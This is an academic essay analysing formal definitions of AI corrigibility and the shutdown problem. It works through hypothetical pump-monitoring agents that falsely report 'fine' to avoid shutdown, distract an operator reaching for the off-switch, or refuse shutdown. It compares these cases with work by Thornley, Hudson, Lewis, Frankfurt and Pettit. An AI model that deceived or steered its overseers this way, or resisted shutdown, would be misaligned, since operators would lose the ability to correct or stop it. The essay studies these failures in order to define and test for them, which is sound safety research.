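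Causal indifference discourages the conditional steerer if a distraction has some downside for the agent. For example, setting off an alarm at the other end of the building takes effort and gains the agent nothing once the press is fixed. If the distraction has no downside, the agent has no reason to avoid it.

### What the agent prefers

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, starts from the agent's preferences. He wants agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. In his model, the agent estimates that the button will be pressed with probability g if it leaves the button alone, a lower probability f if it tries to prevent a press, and a higher probability h if it tries to cause one. The agent's choice changes only the probability of a press.

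Suppose the pump agent has found a fault and the operator stops about half of the pumps reported as faulty. The probability of shutdown is g = 0.5 if the agent reports the fault plainly, f = 0 if it says "fine", and h = 1 if it exaggerates the fault. The agent will say "fine" if it prefers running to being off, since that makes running certain, and will exaggerate if it prefers being off.

Thornley proves that agents behave this way under certain assumptions, most of which are standard conditions on rational choice. Two further theorems suggest that useful agents will often prefer one outcome to the other, and that more patient agents will give up more now to influence a later press. The theorems also guide design, because we can rely on an agent to leave the button alone only if it violates at least one of their assumptions.

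One candidate assumption is indifference to attempted button manipulation, meaning that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did about the button. An agent that disliked lying for its own sake would violate this assumption, and might report the fault even though it would rather keep running.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it on command. Thorstad adds a step to the model in which a human may request shutdown before the agent decides what to do about the button. The request could matter in two ways:

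- It is evidence that carrying on is dangerous, so the agent may come to prefer shutdown. It can still be indifferent to manipulation as such, but it no longer wants to prevent the press.
- An agent that cares about human wishes will distinguish between honouring a request and thwarting it, so it violates the indifference assumption.

He concludes that the theorem supports fears of existential catastrophe only if agents are also badly mistaken about what humans want or care little about it.

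That is a fair criticism of the argument for catastrophe, and it might apply to the conditional steerer. An operator who is reaching for the switch has more or less made her request, and an agent that took this as a sign of danger would let her press it. The criticism doesn't help with the reassuring agent. Its operator has heard of nothing to object to, so she gives the agent no evidence and no request to honour. Thorstad requires that agents not try to prevent requests, but he sets aside the wider demand for non-deception.

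Under Thornley's requirements, the reassuring agent and the steerer both fail if they are trying to keep the operator from pressing the button, so judging them requires knowing their intentions. Applying his theorem also requires knowing how the agent ranks futures that may never happen, including those that would follow from actions it rejects.

His own later proposal is to train agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length, which gives them no reason to prolong a run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents on this principle in simple grid worlds. They reward neutrality, measured as

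−Σ P(length) log₂ P(length)

which is highest when all possible lengths are equally likely. Thorstad argues that this is expensive. If pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five, a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many more coins it could collect in the longer game.

If we apply neutrality literally to the pump, with "stopped" and "still running" as the two lengths, the reassuring agent scores 0, the candid agent scores about 0.47, and an agent that tosses a coin between "fine" and "fault" scores 1, the maximum. These strange results don't refute the method, because Cullen and colleagues designed it for games in which the agent itself controls the length. But indifference to how long a run lasts gives an agent no reason to tell the operator what she needs to know.

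### Acting as if updates would fail

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, treats shutdown as one way of changing an agent's goal. The paper defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates sent through the designated channel had no effect. An agent with such a goal therefore has no reason to avoid updates.

To construct such a goal, Hudson first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty. The method then calculates the long-run value of each action, assuming the agent refuses. The agent receives this value as an immediate reward, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts updates. Because it considers only the immediate reward, the agent accepts updates but otherwise picks the action that would be best if it refused them.

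Suppose that running the pump is worth 1 to the agent and setting off a distracting alarm costs 0.05. An agent that can refuse shutdown for free has nothing to gain from the alarm. The rewards are:

| Action | Refuses shutdown | Accepts shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 1 | 1 + δ |
| Alarm | 0.95 | 0.95 + δ |

The agent's best choice is to leave the operator alone and shut down if she presses the switch, so the method rules out the conditional steerer. The method's calculation relies on a branch in which the agent refuses to shut down, and the finished agent never enters that branch.

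Hudson's method doesn't rule out the reassuring agent. If the agent could refuse to stop, it would run for the same time whether it reported "fine" or "fault", and it loses nothing by making either report. Hudson notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage the agent from preventing updates in ways that don't set it back, and recommends making sure the agent loses at least a little by disrupting the update channel. That is sensible advice for cables and servers, but an agent usually loses no more by lying than by telling the truth. Hudson relies on the original goal to keep the human informed, so an engineer who wants candour has to include it in that goal before applying the method.

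### Setting her wishes and the facts

None of these interventions covers all the ways the pump agents go wrong. Do(press) catches the refusing agent, and replacing the report with an accurate one catches the reassuring agent. To catch the steerer on a sound pump, an engineer has to intervene earlier, on the operator's wish to stop the pump. The operator then moves to press the switch, and the steerer sees her and distracts her.

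The engineer can combine these tests by setting both the operator's wish and the state of the pump. If the pump's state is the only relevant fact, there are four possible wishes: never stop the agent, stop it if the pump is faulty, stop it if the pump is sound, or always stop it. Each wish can be paired with a sound or a faulty pump, which makes eight cases. Suppose the operator believes the report and presses the switch whenever her wish, given that report, is to stop the agent. The table shows, for each wish, the pump states in which the outcome matches it.

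| Agent | Never stop | Stop if faulty | Stop if sound | Always stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid agent | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Reassuring agent | Both | Sound only | Sound only | Both |
| Refusing agent | Both | Sound only | Faulty only | Neither |
| Conditional steerer | Both | Sound only | Faulty only | Neither |
| Agent that always reports "fault" | Both | Faulty only | Faulty only | Both |
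| Agent that swaps the words | Both | Neither | Neither | Both |
| Agent that stops itself after every fault report and has no working switch | Sound only | Both | Neither | Faulty only |

Only the candid agent gets all eight cases right. One of those cases is an ordinary day, when the pump is sound and the operator wants to stop the agent only if there is a fault. Five of the seven agents do what she wants in that case, so observing ordinary days reveals little. The test also doesn't depend on how bad or how likely a fault is.

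For steering, then, the interventions that matter are on the operator's wishes and the facts she needs. Do(press) adds only presses with other causes, such as a visitor bumping the switch. It is still the easiest of these interventions to carry out, because it requires only pressing the switch and no theory of the operator.

The combined test grows quickly, because n yes-or-no facts give 2ⁿ situations and 2^(2ⁿ) possible wishes about when to stop. Two facts give 16 wishes, and five give more than four billion. An engineer with a complicated system would have to choose which wishes to test and know what the operator might come to care about.

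### Wishes that the agent has changed

This test can't detect one kind of steering. An agent could report every fault truthfully and stop whenever the operator presses, but have talked her into believing that faults don't matter, so that her wish changes from "stop if faulty" to "never stop". The agent still gets all eight cases right, because setting her wish from outside removes the agent's influence on it. Do(press) misses the distraction for the same reason, since an intervention hides whatever the agent does to the variable that the engineer sets.

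To detect this agent, an engineer has to intervene on the agent instead and ask what the operator would have wanted if it had done nothing. A proposal on an AI safety forum combines this comparison with a measure of the operator's power:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Here π is the agent's policy, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and V is the operator's values. Sim is 1 if her values have the same probability distribution under both policies, and it falls towards 0 as the distributions diverge. Empowerment measures how much more the outcome depends on her acting on her values under π than under π₀. The measure considers many values she might have, including unlikely ones, so it can penalise the steerer even when she never wants to press.

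The reassuring agent doesn't change the operator's values, so sim is 1. Whether its false report reduces her power depends on what she would do if the agent were silent. If she would take silence to mean that the pump was sound, a false "fine" leaves her with as much power as silence would. The agent then scores 0, below the candid agent, but the formula doesn't count it as manipulative. If silence would have sent her to look at the pump herself, the false report reduces her power and the score is negative.

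The comparison with a frozen agent also penalises honest teaching. If the agent correctly explains that small leaks are harmless, the operator may stop wanting to shut it down for them, and sim falls just as it would if the agent had misled her. An agent with this goal might also refuse to protect her from somebody else's manipulation, because its help would make her values different from what they would otherwise have been. The proposal suggests imagining the agent frozen only for the present moment, which makes it easier to justify protecting her but doesn't separate teaching from manipulation.

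The author has since withdrawn the formula because of a worse problem in its measure of power. Part of that measure subtracts how good the outcome is, judged by other possible standards, when a person's actions match her values. An agent could therefore score well by ruining the world in exactly those cases, which are common because people's actions usually match their values.

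## Dispositions and the unused power to steer

An intervention such as do(press) reveals how an agent tends to respond, but the agent has that tendency before anyone intervenes. Philosophers call this tendency a disposition. A glass in a cupboard is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing an object actually does seems necessary for it to have its dispositions.

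Such a property could distinguish two agents that leave the same trace. The conditional steerer distracts the operator only if it sees that she is about to press the button. When the pump is sound, it does the same things as the candid agent. If only one of them is corrigible in that case, they must differ in what they would do in other circumstances, or in whatever inside them determines what they would do. Corrigibility would then be at least partly a disposition.

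### "If pressed, it would shut down"

The simplest account of dispositions defines them by conditionals: something is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s exactly when it would give r if it were to undergo s at t. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) states this account in order to refute it. On this account, an agent is now disposed to shut down when its off-switch is pressed exactly when it would shut down if somebody pressed the switch now.

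Like do(press), this conditional detects the refusing agent even on a new pump that never breaks. But the conditional steerer passes because it steers earlier, so that the condition is never met.

The usual way to evaluate what would have happened if the operator had pressed the switch is to keep the past as it was until time t and then add the press. The operator doesn't reach for the switch beforehand, so the steerer has nothing to react to, and it stops. Someone might object that the steerer fails too, because the operator would first have reached for the switch, the steerer would have seen her, and she would have gone off to deal with an alarm. This objection reasons backwards from the press to what must have led up to it, and Lewis points out that such "backtracking" is sometimes out of place.

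### The operator's disposition

C. B. Martin published the standard counterexample to the simple account in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagines a device, the electro-fink, that can make a live wire go dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire is live as long as nobody tests it, but it would not conduct if somebody did. Lewis calls a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as it was tested.

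Lewis observes that an ordinary circuit-breaker is fast enough to serve as the device if the response takes time. Electrocuting somebody, for example, requires current to flow for a while, and the breaker trips after the current starts but before it has flowed long enough.

In the pump example, the operator's disposition to press is like the wire, and the steerer is like the circuit-breaker. She is disposed to press when she learns of a serious fault. The report starts a process in which she reads it, thinks it over, gets up and reaches out. The alarm then interrupts her, and she never gets to the switch. The agent's own disposition to stop survives throughout. (If the alarm drives the pump from her mind, her disposition is finkish. If the agent locks the control-room door instead, she still wants to press and can't, and philosophers would say that her disposition is "masked", like the fragility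 of a glass in packing material. The pump keeps running either way.)

Lewis discusses dispositions that need a partner. A yellow disc is disposed to cause a sensation of yellow in him, and he is disposed to have that sensation when he sees it. If seeing the disc destroyed his disposition but not the disc's, the disc's disposition would be intact but could never show itself. He applies this to Saul Kripke's "killer yellow", an imaginary shade that instantly kills anyone who sees it. The steerer's obedience resembles killer yellow because it is real, but the agent itself removes the partner that obedience needs.

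Control therefore depends on both the operator's disposition to press the button when she has a reason and the agent's disposition to stop when she presses it. Examining how the agent responds to the button covers only the second.

### Whether control is a property of the agent

Lewis holds that dispositions are intrinsic, so exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. He imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and would cast a protective spell if anyone struck it. The glass would not break, but it is still fragile, because it is just like every other glass from the same production line. The sorcerer's disposition protects it. Similarly, anyone who bothers Willie, a weakling with a very big brother, will come to harm because of the brother's disposition.

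The operator loses control of the candid agent when it is installed on a computer where another program would distract her if she reached for the switch. The agent is still a duplicate of every other candid agent, so on Lewis's view it has the same dispositions as they do. Conversely, if somebody unplugs the steerer's camera, the operator can stop the steerer whenever she likes, although its policy hasn't changed.

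Some philosophers think that dispositions can be extrinsic. *The metaphysics of dispositions*, a doctoral thesis, gives the example of a town that becomes vulnerable when its allies withdraw their troops, although nothing inside its walls has changed. Park replies that such examples do not establish that extrinsic dispositions exist. Whether or not we call it an extrinsic disposition, the operator's control is like the town's vulnerability in that a third party can change it without changing her or the agent.

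Lewis's own repair of the simple account suits safety work less well than the account it replaces. Roughly, he says that an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property which, if the object kept it for long enough, would join with the stimulus to cause the response. Suppose an agent contains a working shutdown routine but deletes it within a millisecond of the shutdown button being pressed. If the routine stayed in place, the press would stop the agent, so on Lewis's account the agent is disposed to shut down. It is also disposed not to, and Lewis accepts that one thing can have two opposite dispositions if one of them is finkish. But an engineer needs to know whether the agent would in fact stop if the button were pressed, which is what the simple conditional states.

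*A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) reports that no conditional account of dispositions handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily, and analyses them with causal models instead. For the pump, we can leave "disposition" undefined and add a second conditional, "if the operator came to want to stop the agent, it would not get in her way". The steerer fails this second conditional, just as it fails when an engineer sets the operator's wish from outside.

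### An intervener who never has to act

Harry Frankfurt (1969) invented a case very like the steerer for a different purpose. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* uses it to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently.

In Frankfurt's thought experiment, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his intentions. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will make him decide and do what Black wants, perhaps with a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Black can tell what Jones is going to decide because Jones's face has always twitched before one of the two decisions and never before the other. Jones performs the action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

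The parallel is closest in a run where the pump has a fault that can wait until Monday.

| | Jones and Black | The operator and the steerer |
|---|---|---|
| What the intervener wants | Jones performs a certain action | The operator leaves the switch alone |
| Warning sign | A twitch before the unwanted decision | She moves to press |
| What would follow the sign | Black forces the decision he wants | An alarm draws her away |
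| What actually happens | Jones acts for his own reasons | She decides that the fault can wait |
| What the intervener does | Nothing | Nothing |

Frankfurt argues that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's presence made no difference to what happened. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but this played no part in why he acted. Suppose the leak ruins the floor over the weekend, and the operator later learns what the steerer would have done. It is true that she couldn't have stopped the pump anyway, but this is a poor excuse because she didn't know it when she made her decision.

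Frankfurt also says that what Jones does is not up to him. Fischer develops this point in *Responsibility and Control* (1982). In his version, Black has put a device in Jones's brain that will make him vote for Reagan if he shows any inclination to vote for Carter. Jones decides to vote for Reagan on his own, so the device never intervenes. Fischer compares him with a man whose every decision a neurologist produces. Neither man controls how he votes, but Jones makes his own decision. Fischer writes that "you can be in charge without being in control". In this sense, the operator is in charge of her decision about the leak, although she doesn't control whether the agent stops.

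The analogy is weaker in one respect, because Jones acts whereas the operator fails to act, and failures are harder to judge. Fischer reports an objection from Carl Ginet about a man who wrongly believes that he can stop the rain with a prayer and doesn't bother to say it. His inability isn't why he failed to stop the rain, so Frankfurt's reasoning seems to make him responsible for the continuing rain. Fischer answers that, in the actual course of events, the laws of nature made the rain continue, whereas nothing made Jones vote as he did.

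John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza later discussed a case closer to the pump example. A man sees a child drowning and decides not to swim out, unaware that sharks would have stopped him. They hold him responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. By the same reasoning, the operator is responsible for deciding to leave the switch alone, but perhaps not for the pump running all weekend. Although the agent did nothing, it had a part in the flooding that an accident report blaming her would omit.

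### Could she have pressed?

Many philosophers reject Frankfurt's conclusion, and some of their arguments bear on whether the operator has control after all.

One reply is that Jones had an alternative after all, because he could have produced the sign that sets Black off. The lecture notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* call this reply the "flicker of freedom". The operator likewise could have moved towards the switch. The critic Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes interveners of this kind. Kittle's *Vihvelin and Fischer on 'pre-decisional' intervention* explains that they detect the very early stages of an action and respond to them. But the flicker gives the operator only the power to set off an alarm. Fischer requires an alternative that a person could bring about by intending it, and the operator would intend to stop the pump.

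A different reply uses Martin's finks. Cohen and Handfield report in *Finking Frankfurt* that Michael Smith holds that Jones keeps his ability to do otherwise and that Black merely finks or masks it. They think this works for some classic cases but fails for others, such as that of a drug addict who is happy with his addiction. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues more generally that Frankfurt's stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the common-sense view that responsibility requires being able to do otherwise.

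Smith's reply may preserve the operator's responsibility without giving her control. She has the strength, knowledge and habits needed to press a switch, but she can still lack control, just as a pianist locked out of the concert hall still knows how to play but can't perform for the audience inside.

A further argument suggests that we can't ignore an intervener just because he stays idle. *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* considers interveners who stand ready to help. Suppose the operator can't reach the switch from her wheelchair, but a mechanical arm will press it if it detects her reaching. It seems she can stop the pump, even on days when the arm never moves. If unused help can add to what she is able to do, unused obstruction should be able to reduce it. Yishai Cohen (not the Cohen who criticizes Smith) uses similar cases in *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*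 against Vihvelin's claim that Jones keeps the relevant ability.

The idle alarm counts for control because the operator and her equipment have to stop the agent together. We could reject the symmetry and say that the operator and the arm have the ability only as a pair, but the alarm would still count for this reason.

### Living with a power that nobody uses

The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives a broader reason to care about unused powers. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a kindly master's slave is unfree even if the master never interferes with him, because the slave can act as he likes only while the master permits it. Pettit calls this domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to consider the interests and opinions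 of the people affected.

Pettit later argued that other goods have the same structure. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), he says that part of what a friend gives you is that she would still help if circumstances were somewhat different, for instance if helping were less convenient. An off-switch seems to be valuable in the same way, because its owner wants to be able to stop the agent even when she has no wish to stop it.

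However, the kindly master is more like the candid agent would be if it had the steerer's camera and alarm but would never use them against the operator. That agent would have the power to steer but no disposition to use it. The steerer has both and lacks only an occasion, so it is more like a harsh master whose slave happens never to want anything the master forbids.

One can condemn the steerer without agreeing with Pettit. Pettit criticises Isaiah Berlin's idea of freedom as the absence of interference. Berlin compared options to doors and held that a person's freedom depends on how many are open, including the ones she doesn't try. The steerer would shut the door to the switch as soon as the operator approached it, so the operator is also less free on Berlin's view. Pettit adds that the doors must not stay open merely because a doorkeeper is in a good mood, and only this added requirement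 counts against the candid agent with the camera.

Pettit's critics reject the addition. Matthew Kramer imagines a giant who could easily subjugate his neighbours but prefers to live quietly in a cave. Kramer denies that the giant's power alone makes them unfree. He and Ian Carter hold that people are less free the more probable it is that somebody would prevent them from acting in various ways. By this standard, the candid agent with the camera does not reduce the operator's freedom, but the steerer takes away her freedom to stop the pump, because it would certainly prevent her if she tried.

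Pettit's remedy relies on the people as a whole to keep would-be masters in check. Thomas Simpson objects that a people strong enough to do that could also dominate any one of its members. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the pump. If the engineer appoints a guard to make sure the agent never distracts the operator, the guard can distract her too.

On Pettit's view, even a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate people if it could override them. In *Super-AI*, a Charles Sturt University article about his work, the philosopher Morgan Luck says that if this is bad, the reason is not the loss of freedom, provided that the right kind of agent reduces it. The right kind would give people as much freedom as possible while remaining able to interfere for the right reasons. This is a serious argument about life under a benevolent ruler, but it is a poor defence of an off-switch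 that works only with the AI's permission, because people want an off-switch mainly in case the AI turns out not to be the right kind of agent.

Pettit's condition is easier for an engineer to verify than his critics' condition. She can show that an agent can't use its camera against the operator by unplugging the camera, whereas showing that it never would requires knowing its policy. But this works only for equipment that the agent doesn't need. The agent's reports are also a means of steering, and without them the operator would never hear of a fault.

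### Judging only what the agent did

Someone who finds all this too speculative might argue that we should ask only whether the agent steered during the actual run, since an agent that could have steered and didn't has done nothing wrong.

Fischer and Ravizza's work seems to support this, because they base responsibility on the actual sequence of events. A learner driver who turns right in a dual-control car guides the car, even if her instructor would have forced it right had she tried to go left. They call this guidance control and distinguish it from the power to send the car somewhere else. In the run where the leak can wait, the operator guides her own decision in the same way.

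But their actual sequence includes the process by which the person decided, which a log does not, and they require this process to be responsive to reasons. To check this for the operator, we have to ask whether the same way of thinking would have led her to reach for the switch if the leak had been worse. They set aside what Black or the steerer would have done, but they still rely on what the operator would have done. Fischer suggests the same in his earlier paper, where he says that philosophers have to decode the information in the actual sequence.

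Judging the agent raises the same difficulty. Suppose a sensor records a fault, the agent reports "fine", and nobody presses. Whether the report kept the operator from pressing is a question of actual causation, that is, of what caused a particular event.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl answer such questions with structural causal models. In Halpern's 2015 version of their definition, one fact is a cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred under some change to that fact, possibly with certain other variables held at their actual values. (A further condition removes irrelevant parts from causes that combine several facts.) Consider two operators:

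- Anna presses after every report of a fault. If the agent had reported "fault", she would have pressed, so "fine" caused her not to press.
- Beth never presses on a Friday afternoon. If the agent had reported "fault" on this particular Friday, she would still have left the switch alone, so "fine" made no difference.

If the log doesn't record who was on duty, the trace is the same in both cases: fault, "fine", no press, running. Yet the agent's message kept Anna from pressing and made no difference to whether Beth did. So even in a single run, whether the agent's message kept the operator from pressing isn't a property of the trace. Recording the operator's name would help only if someone already knew her habits.

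The clause about holding other variables fixed matters when the agent has a backup method. Suppose it tells Anna "fine" but would also have set off the alarm if she had reached for the switch. She would not have pressed the switch whatever the agent reported, so a simple "but for" test does not count the message as a cause. Halpern's definition lets us change the report to "fault" while keeping the alarm silent, as it actually was. Anna then presses the switch, so the message was a cause. This result depends on combining a true report with a silent alarm, which this agent would never have allowed.

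Influence counts as steering only if it is of the wrong kind, such as deception or distraction. When the pump is sound and the agent truthfully tells Anna "fine", its report again causes her not to press, because she would have pressed after "fault". This isn't steering, because reports are meant to inform such decisions.

### Causation without counterfactuals

Some philosophers deny that causation depends on counterfactuals. Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe explain it through physical processes, such as the transfer of energy or momentum from one thing to another. If they are right, a sufficiently detailed record of a run might show what caused what without reference to other branches, which would support the fallback.

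Steering is prevention, which is the hardest case for such theories. The outcome here is that nobody pressed the switch, and no energy flows into an event that doesn't happen. Dowe himself brings the counterfactual back to solve this, saying roughly that one event prevents another if it interferes with a process that would otherwise have produced it. Ned Hall, in "Two Concepts of Causation" (2004), similarly separates causes that produce their effects from causes on which the effects merely depend, and places prevention under dependence.

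Regularity theories offer another response. J. L. Mackie (1965) analysed a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. One could then say that "fine" kept Anna from pressing because, in conditions like these, operators who hear "fault" regularly press and operators who hear "fine" don't. This avoids talk of unreal branches but requires evidence from other real runs, so a single trace still isn't enough.

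G. E. M. Anscombe's view of causation is the most favourable to judging a run by itself. In a 1971 lecture, she denied that a claim about a particular cause must rest on a general law, and pointed out that we often simply see one thing cut or push another. A witness might in this sense see the alarm draw the operator away from the switch. It is harder to see what effect a false report of "fine" had on an operator who was already sitting with her coffee and stayed there.

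A rule about conduct can avoid the causal question by banning certain acts regardless of their effects. The earlier rule that the agent must report every fault is one example. Under that rule, lying to Anna and lying to Beth would be equal violations, which seems fair because attempts at deception count too. But somebody has to list the forbidden acts in advance, which is difficult because an act such as sounding an alarm at the other end of the building is usually innocent.

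### Conduct and character

Frankfurt's distinction between judging a person's character and judging his action helps with the steerer. Before he introduces Black, Frankfurt describes another Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons and then receives a threat demanding that he do it. The threat terrifies him so much that he forgets his decision and acts only from fear. Frankfurt says the earlier decision may matter when we judge Jones's character, but not when we judge the action, because it didn't bring the action about.

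An agent's conduct can likewise be corrigible when the agent itself is not. On a day when the pump is sound, the steerer reports truthfully and leaves the operator alone. Its conduct is as good as the candid agent's, and it would be unjust to record an offence. The steerer still isn't corrigible, because it would have distracted the operator if she had moved to press. An objector can therefore be right that an agent did nothing wrong on a quiet day without showing that the agent is corrigible.

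An agent can also have the same effect as steering without being disposed to steer. Suppose a speck of dirt makes the candid agent misread its gauge and report "fine" on a faulty pump. The report keeps Anna from pressing, as steering would, but it is an honest mistake.

The two verdicts are useful to different people. Someone investigating why the floor flooded last weekend needs to know what the agent did and what its messages caused. An engineer deciding whether to leave the agent in charge for another year needs to know about its character, since next year's runs may include situations absent from past runs. A clean record is evidence about character only to the extent that it includes situations where a worse agent would have behaved differently.

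Character also comes in degrees. An agent might distract the operator in one of every hundred cases in which she moves to press, or only when a shutdown would interrupt a long job. A plain conditional such as "if she moved to press, it would leave her alone" cannot express these degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman make the same objection about fragility, because one glass can be more disposed to break than another. They propose, roughly, that an object has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. These cases vary in details such as how hard the blow is and where it lands.

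For the steerer, the cases would differ in how serious the fault is, who is on duty, what the agent is doing at the time, and how much warning it gets. Somebody has to choose which cases count and what proportion of them is enough. Ninety-nine per cent may be enough for a pump if the floor also has a drain, but it is worrying if the remaining one per cent are the cases in which the operator most needs to press.

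## Motives and the agent's internals

Two agents can follow the same policy for different reasons. Suppose both report "fine" on every pump and stop whenever somebody presses the switch, exactly as the reassuring agent does. The clinging agent does this because it wants to keep running. The lazy agent doesn't care whether it runs, but it dislikes filling in the form that comes with every fault report.

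To put numbers on this, let a lie cost either agent 1 point. Running is worth 10 points to the clinging agent, and the form costs the lazy agent 2. (Ignoring a press costs each of them 20, so they never do it.) On a faulty pump, their options are worth:

| | "Fine" | "Fault" | "Fault", if the operator is certain to leave the switch alone | "Fault", if there is no form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinging agent | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
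| Lazy agent | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Both agents do better by reporting "fine", so they behave differently only if the inspection example changes. If the operator is certain to leave the switch alone, the clinging agent reports the fault, because 10 is more than 9, but the lazy agent still lies. If the engineer removes the form, the lazy agent reports the fault, but the clinging agent still lies.

### Judging by behaviour

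Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability in terms of an agent's policy and its consequences. They acknowledge that this departs from Soares and colleagues, who forbid attempts to manipulate or deceive. They also acknowledge that formalising corrigibility directly would probably need a formal account of intent. They still prefer the behavioural definition because it is easier to test. A tester doesn't need access to the agent's internals or assumptions about its design, such as that it maximises a utility function.

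On this view, the clinging agent and the lazy agent get the same verdict. That seems right for the operator, because she hears nothing about the fault from either one. A definition would be of little use to her if it excused the lazy agent because that agent meant no harm.

It is less satisfactory for an engineer who wants to repair the agent, because removing the form fixes the lazy agent but not the clinging one, and she can't tell from the policy in the original example which one she has.

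### Judging by intention

Taking "must not attempt to manipulate" literally requires a definition of what an agent is attempting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. In simplified form, an agent that does *a* intends to affect a variable O if, for some alternative action *a′*,

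E[u | a] ≤ E[u | a′, with O set to the value it would have had under a]

Here u is the agent's utility. For the clinging agent, let *a* be "fine", *a′* be "fault", and O be whether the operator presses. The inequality becomes 9 ≤ 10, which is true, so the agent intends to affect whether the operator presses. For the lazy agent it becomes −1 ≤ −2, which is false.

An agent with several motives needs a more careful test. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. If the fate of either one were already fixed, he would still plant it to kill the other, so testing one death at a time detects no intention to kill anybody. Similarly, suppose an agent values running at 10 and loses 2 points by filling in the form. It gets 9 for saying "fine". Reporting the fault is worth 8 if the operator is certain not to press, 0 if there is no form, and 10 if both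 hold, so honesty is the better choice only when both are guaranteed. Under the full definition, the agent therefore intends to affect every variable in a minimal set whose values, if guaranteed together, would make another choice better.

The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the modeller includes. In another of their examples, a man can save two strangers and ruin his new shoes, save a third stranger and keep them clean, or do nothing. He saves the third. If his choice is compared only with doing nothing, he intends only to save a life. If the comparison includes saving the two others, he also intends to spare his shoes. For the pump, the alternatives have to include the candid report, or the definition may miss the motive that matters.

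Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this work to identify the particular outcomes an agent intends in particular circumstances. They consider a recommendation algorithm whose goal is to keep its user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app open, which also serves that goal. Under the earlier definition of intending a specific outcome, the algorithm intends her to watch only when she falls asleep, although it has no influence over that. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent intends an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

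What an agent intends depends on its own model of the world. Ward and colleagues discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and, in his nervousness, runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. By the same reasoning, an agent can't intend to prevent a press if its model of the world contains no operator. Trial-and-error training might produce such an agent if runs that began with "fine" lasted longer and earned more reward. The agent would then say "fine" out of habit, but the operator would be as badly informed as if the agent had intended to prevent the press.

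Under an intent-based definition, therefore, neither the lazy agent nor the agent with the habit is attempting to manipulate. Both would count as corrigible if corrigibility only forbade such attempts, so the definition must also include a behavioural requirement of candour.

### Finding intentions by experiment

An AI system's beliefs and utilities are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention. They treat an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to every version of its environment. The agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed, and the guarantee covers no more than is needed to cause the change.

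By their Theorem 14, this definition agrees with the one based on beliefs and utilities if the agent chooses an optimal policy under every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only when doing so gives it strictly more utility. The second condition settles ties in favor of the alternative policy. If the clinging agent incurred no penalty for lying, both reports would be worth 10 once the operator was certain not to press. Without the second condition, the agent might then keep lying out of indifference, and an observer would miss its intention.

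Ward and colleagues apply the test to an existing experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on that version, the agent continued to the end of the level. Getting the coin had therefore not been a sufficient reason for going there. Agents trained with the coin in many places changed course.

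Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped if the user mentioned a banana straight away, but continued if the user mentioned an apple. This fits the definition well, but another of their examples doesn't. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. They suggest that the added sentence may have made the model recognise the text as bomb-making instructions, or may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

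Telling a pump agent that the operator won't press the button today causes a similar problem. The agent may not believe it, or may take it as a sign that somebody is testing it. The test requires changing one outcome and nothing else, but a sentence in a prompt usually changes more than that.

### Judging by mechanism

In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Evan Hubinger (2019) asks what process produces a model's behaviour. He wants a property that training can find fairly easily and that an overseer can verify. He argues that verifying a behavioural property requires testing every input, whereas an overseer can verify a mechanistic property by inspecting the model.

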